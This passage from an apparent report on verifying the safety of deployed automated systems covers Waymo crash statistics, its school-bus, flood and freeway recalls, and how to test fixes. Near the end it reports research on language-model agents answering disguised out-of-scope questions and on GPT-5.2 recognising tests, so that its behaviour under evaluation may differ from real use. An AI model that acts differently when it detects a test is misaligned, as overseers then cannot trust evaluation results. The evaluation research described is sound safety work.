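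Waymo's baseline rate for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, nearly as high as the 4.06 that Jacobs gives for all police-reported crashes. Waymo's rate is high partly because it corrects for under-reporting and gives more weight to busy districts. Even so, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so the reduction does not seem to depend much on Waymo's choice of baseline.

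Insurance claims can be used to check incident rates without relying on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The Swiss Re study covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has driven.

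### Averages that hide a bad region

A fleet-wide crash rate can look good even if the system performs badly in part of its domain. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles in dry weather and 20 in heavy rain, but drives only 1% of its miles in heavy rain. Its overall rate is 1.19 crashes per million miles. If human drivers average four crashes per million miles overall and eight in equally heavy rain, the fleet looks much safer than they are, but its crash rate in heavy rain is 2.5 times theirs.

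Waymo's own averages combine crash types with very different results. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of them by hitting Waymo's cars from behind, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did but were only 40% less likely to be rear-ended.

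Results also differ by city. In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crash severities and years, and IIHS did not weight its baseline towards the parts of the city where Waymo drives most.

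A small sample can also make a city's record look better than it is. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. The human rate implies 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of none. In Los Angeles, where the human rate implies about ten, a clean record is strong evidence of a lower crash rate.

An assessor should choose the regions to compare before looking at the results. Comparing 20 cities at the 95% confidence level produces, on average, one apparent difference by chance even if no real differences exist.

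### Criticisms and replies

Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answered that we do not know, but accepted that computers have real advantages, such as never driving drunk. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees and puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile at about a tenth of the human rate. There is strong evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where it drives, but this evidence does not extend to automated vehicles in general. Other companies do not publish their mileage (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026), so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

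Researchers can learn something about those companies without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types with the human mix, partly through quasi-induced exposure, which treats cars hit through no fault of their drivers as a rough sample of the traffic on the road. If single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human crashes, then the fleet's single-vehicle crash rate, relative to the human rate, has either fallen by more than its overall crash rate or risen by less, but the mix alone cannot show which.

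Critics also object to using the average human driver as a baseline, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The insurance comparison with newer cars addresses a related objection about vehicle equipment, but not the one about drivers. Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars under human supervision crashed about as often as human drivers.

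Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to injure, but this is unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo says that its injury count includes people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

It is unclear how speed and darkness affect the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and a larger share than for human drivers happened in the dark. These shares don't measure crash rates, because a fleet that drives more at night will have more of its crashes then even if darkness doesn't make it more likely to crash. Waymo says it cannot adjust for time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual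 averages.

### Fatal crashes and the RAND calculation

In 2016, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. This follows from the rule for clean test runs, since 3 ÷ 275 million is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate RAND used. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

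At the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was less than 4 million miles short of RAND's 275 million. It had driven roughly 100 million miles in the first half of the year, so at that pace it would have passed RAND's figure in July. Reaching that mileage does not complete RAND's test, which also requires that nobody has died. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven enough to report a statistically significant result for deaths alone. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. RAND's baseline also covered all US roads, including the rural roads and freeways that are largely missing from Waymo's record.

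Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out deaths from mistakes that only an automated car would make.

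### Near misses as early indicators

Minor events provide evidence much sooner than deaths. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of the two mildest classes of event.

Near misses predict severe events when both have the same cause and chance determines which one happens, as with a car that runs red lights. They are a poor guide when the causes differ. For example, a car that brakes sharply for plastic bags will cause many near misses with the cars behind it, but these can't be used to judge whether it can detect a cyclist at night.

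An assessor also cannot assume a fixed ratio between minor and severe events. In Waymo's human baseline, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, and the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. There were three. Applying the human ratio would have overstated Waymo's serious crashes by a factor of three, and it could understate them for another system.

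An assessor can test the link in these steps:

1. Define a near miss in measurable terms, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 15 miles per hour.
2. Sort near misses and severe incidents by cause, and calculate both rates for each part of the domain.
3. Use the near misses from one period to predict the severe incidents of the next, and check whether this works better than using the overall average.
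4. Repeat the check whenever the system or its safeguards change.

Waymo's three serious crashes are far too few for the third step, but 80 airbag crashes might be enough to test whether near misses predict moderately severe crashes.

The last step matters because a change in safeguards can break the link between near misses and incidents. In the retailer's case, staff must approve refunds above $50, and each wrongful refund they stop is a near miss. Suppose they stop 60 a month between $50 and $100, and the retailer then removes the approval rule for that range. Those 60 near misses will become wrongful refunds. Anyone tracking only near misses would see a drop and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

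### Old exposure and new software

A crash rate calculated over several years covers many versions of the software. Waymo combines all of them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and notes that recent miles dominate because its fleet has grown. The combined rate is a sound basis for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far. It is weaker evidence about the current version, since an update could introduce a fault that barely changes the rate for months. Waymo relies on its tests and safety case to judge new releases.

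Counting only the current version avoids this problem but discards most of the evidence. A compromise is to give the old record a weight w between 0 and 1:

rate = (w × old incidents + new incidents) ÷ (w × old exposure + new exposure)

Suppose the retailer updates its agent after the month with 14 wrongful refunds, and the new version pays six in its first 200,000 conversations.

| Weight of the old record | Estimated wrongful refunds per million | Approximate 95% interval |
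|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 10 to 26 |
| 0.25 | 21.1 | 10 to 39 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 11 to 65 |

Insurers use a similar method, called credibility weighting, to combine a customer's short record with broader experience. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies it to automated vehicles whose operational design domain changes, with Waymo's mileage as the example. If a verifier halved the weight of the miles Waymo drove before 2026, the company's total to June would fall from 271 million to about 186 million.

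The weight given to an earlier version's record should reflect how much has changed, and the verifier should set it before seeing the new results. If each version's incident rate has predicted the next one's well, the old record deserves a high weight. Developers can also run the same tests on both versions. If the update affected only how the retailer's agent handles Spanish, the retailer can discount the earlier Spanish conversations and keep full weight on the English ones. Miles driven in dry cities deserve little weight in a claim about driving in snow, even if the software is unchanged.

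The retailer can also keep the old version running for a while and assign customers to the two versions at random. Both then face the same fraudsters, holidays and products, so a difference in their rates is more likely to come from the update. Even if the update doubled the rate from 14 to 28 per million, 500,000 conversations on each version would usually be too few to show it, though 2 million on each would usually be enough.

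## Tracing incidents back to the domain and the tests

Suppose that in a later month, again with 1 million conversations, the auditors find 31 wrongful refunds instead of the 13.9 that the retailer expected from its tests. If 13.9 were the true average and the refunds were independent, the chance of finding 31 or more would be about 1 in 19,000 by the Poisson formula. Unless one fraudster caused many of them, chance is a poor explanation. The retailer has probably misjudged how often the agent fails or how often it meets difficult requests.

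### Comparing the forecast with the record

Breaking the total down by situation narrows the search:

| Situation | Forecast | Found | Chance of at least this many if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.97 | 1 | 62% |
| Disputed orders | 2.9 | 4 | 33% |
| Deliberate manipulation | 10 | 26 | 0.002% |

Nearly all of the excess comes from manipulation, so the retailer counts the attempts. If customers made 2,600 attempts instead of the estimated 1,000, the agent still failed on 1% of them and the traffic estimate was wrong. If they made about 1,000, the agent failed on 2.6%, and the tests underestimated its failure rate. Suppose the second explanation is right.

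A surprisingly low count may only mean that routine checks missed many cases, so the retailer should compare the forecast with an audited count or one corrected for missed cases.

One month of data can reveal only large errors. If the forecast is right, the chance of finding 21 or more wrongful refunds in a month is less than 5%, so the retailer might investigate at 21. This rule would catch a doubling of the true rate about 92% of the time, but a 50% rise only about half the time. Combining several months of data makes smaller errors easier to detect.

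### Sorting incidents into four classes

To find out where the tests went wrong, the retailer asks three questions about each incident. Was it inside the domain? Had testers tried the conditions that caused it? If so, what did they find? The answers sort the 31 refunds into four classes, each with its own remedy:

| Class | Example | Refunds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | A customer switches from Spanish to Catalan and the language classifier misses it | 3 | Enforce the limit, or redraw it and test the new conditions |
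| Inside but untested | A customer forwards an email with a false approval | 14 | Add forwarded text to the list of attributes and write tests for it |
| Inside and tested with a pass | The payment system replies slowly, so the agent pays twice | 3 | Repair the test |
| Inside, with a known and accepted failure | A customer tells a convincing lie about a broken kettle | 11 | Compare the rate with the accepted one |

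The forecast of 13.9 covered only failures the testers had found and measured, so it should be compared with the 11 accepted failures, which is close to the forecast. The other 20 refunds happened outside the domain, in situations nobody had listed, or in situations where tests had wrongly suggested the agent was reliable.

Investigators can often identify the cause by replaying the conversation with one thing changed. If the agent pays in 7 of 50 replays with the forwarded email and in none of 50 without it, the email is very probably part of the cause. Since no test included a forwarded email, the incident counts as untested, even if testers tried the same language, task and sum.

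When a test passed and the agent later failed in the same conditions, the testers may have checked the wrong thing, run the test too few times, or tested an earlier version of the agent. In the double-payment case, the test copy of the payment system always replied at once, so the test never triggered a retry. Testers can fix this by adding realistic delays to the copy.

A failure belongs in the accepted class only if somebody wrote down the expected rate and approved it before release. Otherwise, the developers could call any embarrassing failure a known one afterwards. They may also prefer to classify incidents as outside the domain, because those failures don't count against the agent's test results. Someone outside the development team should therefore sort the incidents independently and discuss any disagreements with the developers.

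### Waymo and the school buses

Starting in September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it used to notify the agency of a recall.

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no trouble with school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Because of this change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

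The first event that Waymo later linked to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. NHTSA began investigating after a media report of an event in Atlanta on the same date (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). There, a car coming from a side street stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

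Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

Austin's school district made its own count of illegal passings using cameras on its buses. Its letter to Waymo (Austin ISD, 2025) listed 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because Waymo had only begun installing them that day and some cars didn't have them until the 17th.

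The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. The morning period ran from 5:20 to 9:30, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

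After reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. All the vehicles already had the new software, which Waymo believed had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district reported another incident on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, and two more followed in January. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, gave a preliminary account of the first January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

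At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody crashed, and the board has not determined the cause of the incident.

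Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had counted 23 incidents and had again asked Waymo not to operate when students were using the buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

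NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, so the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The agency marked its total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

Even if most incidents came after the fix, the rate may have fallen. The fault was widespread for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the update, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If, hypothetically, 20 incidents happened in those nine weeks and 30 in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%.

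### Which class the school-bus incidents belong to

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the information that an investigator would need to sort the incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to provide the following, among other things:

- the operational design domain in each area, and whether each incident happened inside it;
- the exact software version in each incident;
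- the time at which the car requested remote assistance, and video of the assistance;
- how Waymo first learned of the incident;
- the related tests, with their results, and related design changes since March 2020;
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

The last item provides the exposure that NHTSA's routine crash reports lack.

The January incident seems to have happened inside the domain. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the car was on a city street with a 35 mph speed limit. Adding school buses to the list of excluded conditions would not have helped much, because a car can meet one on almost any street. An exclusion for school travel times, which the district asked for, would have been easy to enforce with a clock and a calendar.

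Waymo either had not tested the situations that led to the incidents before the fix, or had tested them and the software had passed. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests run before the August release, so it does not show which was the case. If Waymo had tested stopped school buses only with earlier software, those results did not cover the new release, because a change to the prediction software had altered how an older feature behaved.

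An investigator has to separate the causes of the incidents that occurred after the fix. Waymo reported that it had validated the fix before installing it, so if the same fault caused a later incident, the validation needs to be improved. In the preliminary account of 12 January, the car stopped correctly but then received a wrong answer from the assistant, which suggests a different problem. Correcting how the car predicts the intentions of other road users would not prevent this. Waymo might need to show the assistant a clearer image, ask a second person, or stop the car from passing an extended stop arm whatever the assistant answers.

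### How to verify a fix

A verifier needs evidence that the developers found the cause and that the incident rate fell. The work can follow these steps:

1. Recreate the incident in a test and run it on the old version. If the old version passes, the test has not captured the cause.
2. Run the same test on the new version, with many variations.
3. Check for side effects. A car that is more willing to wait for a school bus may also be more likely to block an ambulance.
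4. Before release, choose the type of incident to count, the unit of exposure, the start date and the reduction to demonstrate.
5. Count incidents in use until there is enough exposure to judge the claim, and investigate the cause of each one.

For the last step, the rule for clean test runs gives the exposure needed to support a claimed reduction with 95% confidence when no incidents occur:

clean exposure = 3 ÷ (old rate × (1 − claimed reduction))

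Twelve citations in about seven weeks is a rate of about 1.7 a week. A 90% reduction would leave 0.17 a week, so supporting that claim takes 3 ÷ 0.17, or roughly 18 weeks without a citation, at equal exposure. The time depends heavily on the claim:

| Claimed reduction | Weeks without a citation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 9 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 99% | 175 |

These figures treat the old citation rate as exact. Allowing for chance in the original 12 citations raises the time needed to show a 90% reduction from 18 weeks to about 20. If one citation occurs during the period, the simpler calculation, which treats the old rate as exact, gives about 28 weeks.

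Equal exposure means the cars meet as many stopped school buses each week as before. Weeks in the summer holidays therefore add almost no exposure, and a week in which the cars meet twice as many buses counts as two.

The district's figures allow a rough check of the November update. Its count rose by four, from 19 on 20 November to 23 in late January, a period with about six school weeks if holidays took up three. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, about nine incidents would have been expected. A 90% reduction would have left about one, and the chance of four or more would then have been about 1%. The rate therefore seems to have fallen, but by much less than 90%. The counts are too small to rule out no improvement, since an unchanged rate would produce four or fewer incidents about 5% of the time.

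Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March is stronger evidence of improvement. Excluding the summer holidays, the period from March to early November has about 20 to 25 school weeks, enough to support a 90% reduction if exposure and policing stayed the same. But a period that begins just after the last citation necessarily contains none, so a verifier would prefer to start at a date Waymo had fixed beforehand, such as the date of an update. The lack of citations is also weak evidence of what the November 2025 update achieved by itself, because incidents continued after the update and Waymo may have made other changes since.

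A citation is also issued only if someone notices the passing and a police officer or other official acts on it. Waymo's own monitoring found the event of 22 September, but it led to no citation. A verifier should therefore also ask for the number of passings in Waymo's logs before and after each change.

The way to verify the fix is to compare the cars' rate with their own earlier rate, rather than with that of human drivers. The five people who drove past the bus on 12 January suggest that the human standard is low, so a robotaxi could do better than that and still have an unfixed fault.

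### Restricting operation while preparing a fix

Demonstrating a 90% reduction takes months, so a company has to decide how to operate in the meantime. In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive before it had a software fix.

The first recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water it might not be able to cross. It slowed but kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a permanent fix.

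The restriction was not enough. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo then paused service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the *Dallas Observer*'s *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, which cites the *New York Times*. Waymo had believed it could correct the software without interrupting service.

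In April, the car detected the water but responded wrongly. The restriction did not change that response but relied on predicting which roads would flood, so an unexpected flood could still put a car in the same situation. To judge such a restriction, a verifier could apply it to past storms and count how many flooded roads it would have left open.

The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo again restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes.

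Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. The update improved how the cars recognise construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had occurred despite corrective actions taken after earlier incidents in May (CBS News,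 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued tests with trained people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problems.

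A freeway ban is easier to enforce than a flood restriction because freeways are fixed on a map. While the ban is in force, it prevents the hazard almost completely, but it provides no evidence of whether the fix works, since cars that stay off freeways meet no freeway construction zones. A company can gather that evidence only once the cars return, so it could begin with a few cars, or with trained drivers on board, and expand as the cars pass through more of these zones without incident.

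About 19 weeks passed between the return to freeways and the closure on Route 101. A verifier who counted weeks might have accepted the fix by then, but it would be better to count the closures that cars encountered. The service area also changed during this period, because Waymo expanded in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026).

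Clustering weakens the evidence further. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in April and May, but on only three dates. If the cars on each date met the same closure, there were only three independent failures. Counting 13 would overstate the earlier incident rate and make a later quiet period look like stronger evidence of improvement than it is.

### Tests that incidents should leave behind

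Developers should write a regression test for each incident, which they run on every new version to check that the old failure has not returned. They should run it even if they have not changed the feature involved, as the August 2025 release shows.

A test that only repeats the recorded event is too narrow, because a new version can pass it and still contain another cause of the same harm. In the freeway incidents, for example, Waymo's cars missed ramp closure signs in April, and the company's first measures dealt with known closures. In May, the cars entered by a different route, between cones in the next lane.

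For a stopped school bus, testers could vary:

- the direction from which the car approaches: from behind, from the front or from a side street;
- the moment at which it arrives: as the bus prepares to load, during loading or as loading ends;
- what other drivers do: wait or pass;
- what the remote assistant does: answer correctly, answer wrongly or not answer.

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 tests. They include situations like those in Atlanta and on 12 January, and many that have not been in the news. The verifier can show the developers 36 of them and keep 18 back. If the new version passes all 36 but fails six of the hidden ones, the developers have probably fixed the examples they were shown without fixing the cause.

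The retailer can vary the lamp refund test in the same way, for example by replacing Catalan with Portuguese or Galician. In each test, the system should hand over to staff. If the retailer later adds Catalan to the domain, the system should instead respond to the original test in Catalan and give no refund until the lamp arrives, so staff should review the old tests whenever they change the domain.

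## Applying the procedure to general-purpose models and agents

The retailer's agent runs on a language model that the model's developer also sells for tutoring, programming and many other uses. The retailer can define an operating domain for refunds, but the developer cannot list everything people will do with the model. Safety specialists disagree about whether anyone can assess the risk of such a model by itself, or only the risk of each product built on it.

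### Whether to assess the model or each use

Khlaaf argues for assessing each use separately, because the likelihood and severity of a hazard both vary with the application. If a model invents a fact in one answer in 1,000, the error is a nuisance in a quiz game but dangerous in a pharmacy. An average error rate over all uses does not describe either product, so good scores on general benchmarks do not show that any particular deployment is safe.

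The opposing argument is that some people decide for themselves how to use a model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore the domain in the manual and look for a product that enforces its limits badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore prioritizes measuring what malicious users could do with models. It calls for harder tests of offensive cyber ability and for uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to an attacker's capabilities. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run them without oversight, with nobody to enforce a domain.

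Which assessment is more useful depends on who controls the model's users and tools. Suppose a developer offers one model in three ways:

| Deployment | Who can enforce a domain | What limits the harm | Evidence an assessor needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | The retailer, through logins, tools and the payment system | Mainly the payment limit | Failure rates in the retailer's own traffic |
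| Public chatbot | The developer, in part, since users choose the tasks | The model's abilities and the developer's safeguards | Tests on real traffic, and tests of dangerous abilities |
| Downloadable model | Nobody, after release | The model's abilities and the user's resources | Tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed |

The developer can test dangerous abilities once and share the results with every business that uses its model. It cannot do the retailer's part, because it does not know the retailer's refund rules or how often customers lie. The retailer also needs some of the developer's results, because a customer could ask the refund agent to write attack code, and the payment limit would not prevent that.

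*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operational design domain for agents based on language models. As in robotics, the domain covers physical surroundings, sensors and context such as the time of day. It adds rules about authorisation and social norms such as privacy. Within the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If conditions deteriorate, the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

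Bensalem and colleagues think nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance. They therefore propose checking each plan against the user's intent and the rules, then against current conditions, and again during execution. If each check meets its guarantee in 99% of runs, all three do so in at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 97%, even if their failures are related. The paper reports no experiment, and its open problems include how to estimate these probabilities from real runs.

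### Agents that answer outside their purpose

A deployer often states an agent's purpose only in the model's written instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep to such a purpose. Its 21 agents included a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each agent's instructions described its role, what it could and could not do, and how to decline other requests. Each agent received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 outside it in each of three languages (English, Chinese and Hindi).

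The outside questions came from a standard multiple-choice exam set. The researchers asked each one plainly and then had a language model disguise it as part of the agent's ordinary work. In one example, the medical scheduler refuses to convert 8 2/4 into an improper fraction, but answers 17/2 when the question is presented as a compliance audit of a customer's "mixed-number transaction". Another model judged about 98.6% of the disguised questions to be equivalent to the originals.

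These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Accepted within its purpose | Refused plain outside questions | Refused disguised outside questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
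| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The figures show that a model can refuse nearly every openly out-of-scope question and still answer most of the disguised ones. They do not describe what a retailer would buy today, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as their leading models.

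Lei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but their results for disguised questions are mixed. When they turned on reasoning in seven sizes of Qwen-3, the refusal rate fell for four sizes and rose for three, in one case from 24% to 93%.

The researchers also tried two remedies that need no retraining. One adds a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to focus on its original instructions. The other asks the model to reduce the request to its simplest form before responding. The reminder had very different effects on different models:

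| Model | Accepted within its purpose, before and after | Refused disguised questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27 billion) | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on how common outside requests are. Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's million monthly conversations are disguised outside requests, and its agent performs like Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reminder would stop about 1,130 more of them but turn away about 400,000 more legitimate customers, or about 350 for each additional request it stops. Simplifying the request first turns away fewer legitimate customers. With that remedy, the model accepts 81.9% of legitimate questions and refuses 70.6% of disguised ones. Lei and colleagues'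 overall score gives acceptance and refusal equal weight, regardless of how common each kind of request is. It therefore ranks Mistral above the largest Qwen model, although Mistral turns away more than a quarter of legitimate questions.

A bank's chatbot does no harm by answering an exam question. Lei and colleagues treat such an answer as a sign that the agent could break more important rules, but they did not test this. The retailer can use their method with harmful out-of-scope requests, such as asking for another customer's address. It should still enforce its limits on payments and data with ordinary software.

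### Why test results may not carry over to use

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

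A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider, while working, whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of runs on tests designed to tempt it into deception, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that such awareness has already influenced the results of some tests. The effect could be large. If a model leaked data in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised the test 99% of the time, the measured leak rate would be only 0.01%.

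Real tasks also run longer than most tests. An agent writing software may use its tools hundreds of times in one session. If each step had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, a session of 300 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one harmful step. Steps are often not independent, because an early mistake stays in the conversation. In Lei and colleagues' test of a human-resources agent, Llama-3.3 at first refused 68.9% of disguised out-of-scope questions, but only 2.8% after it had answered one.

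Users also combine tools in ways nobody has tested. Twenty tools allow 3.2 million sequences of five calls. An email reader and a refund tool may each pass their own tests but together let a forwarded email trigger a payment. A deployer can reduce the number of sequences by limiting the tools and the length of a run, so Bensalem and colleagues' autonomy envelope is useful for testing as well as control.

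### Tests built from real traffic

Developers can make tests harder to recognise, and closer to actual operating conditions, by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI in these steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
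4. Have another model, the grader, label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use their shares as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study that used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

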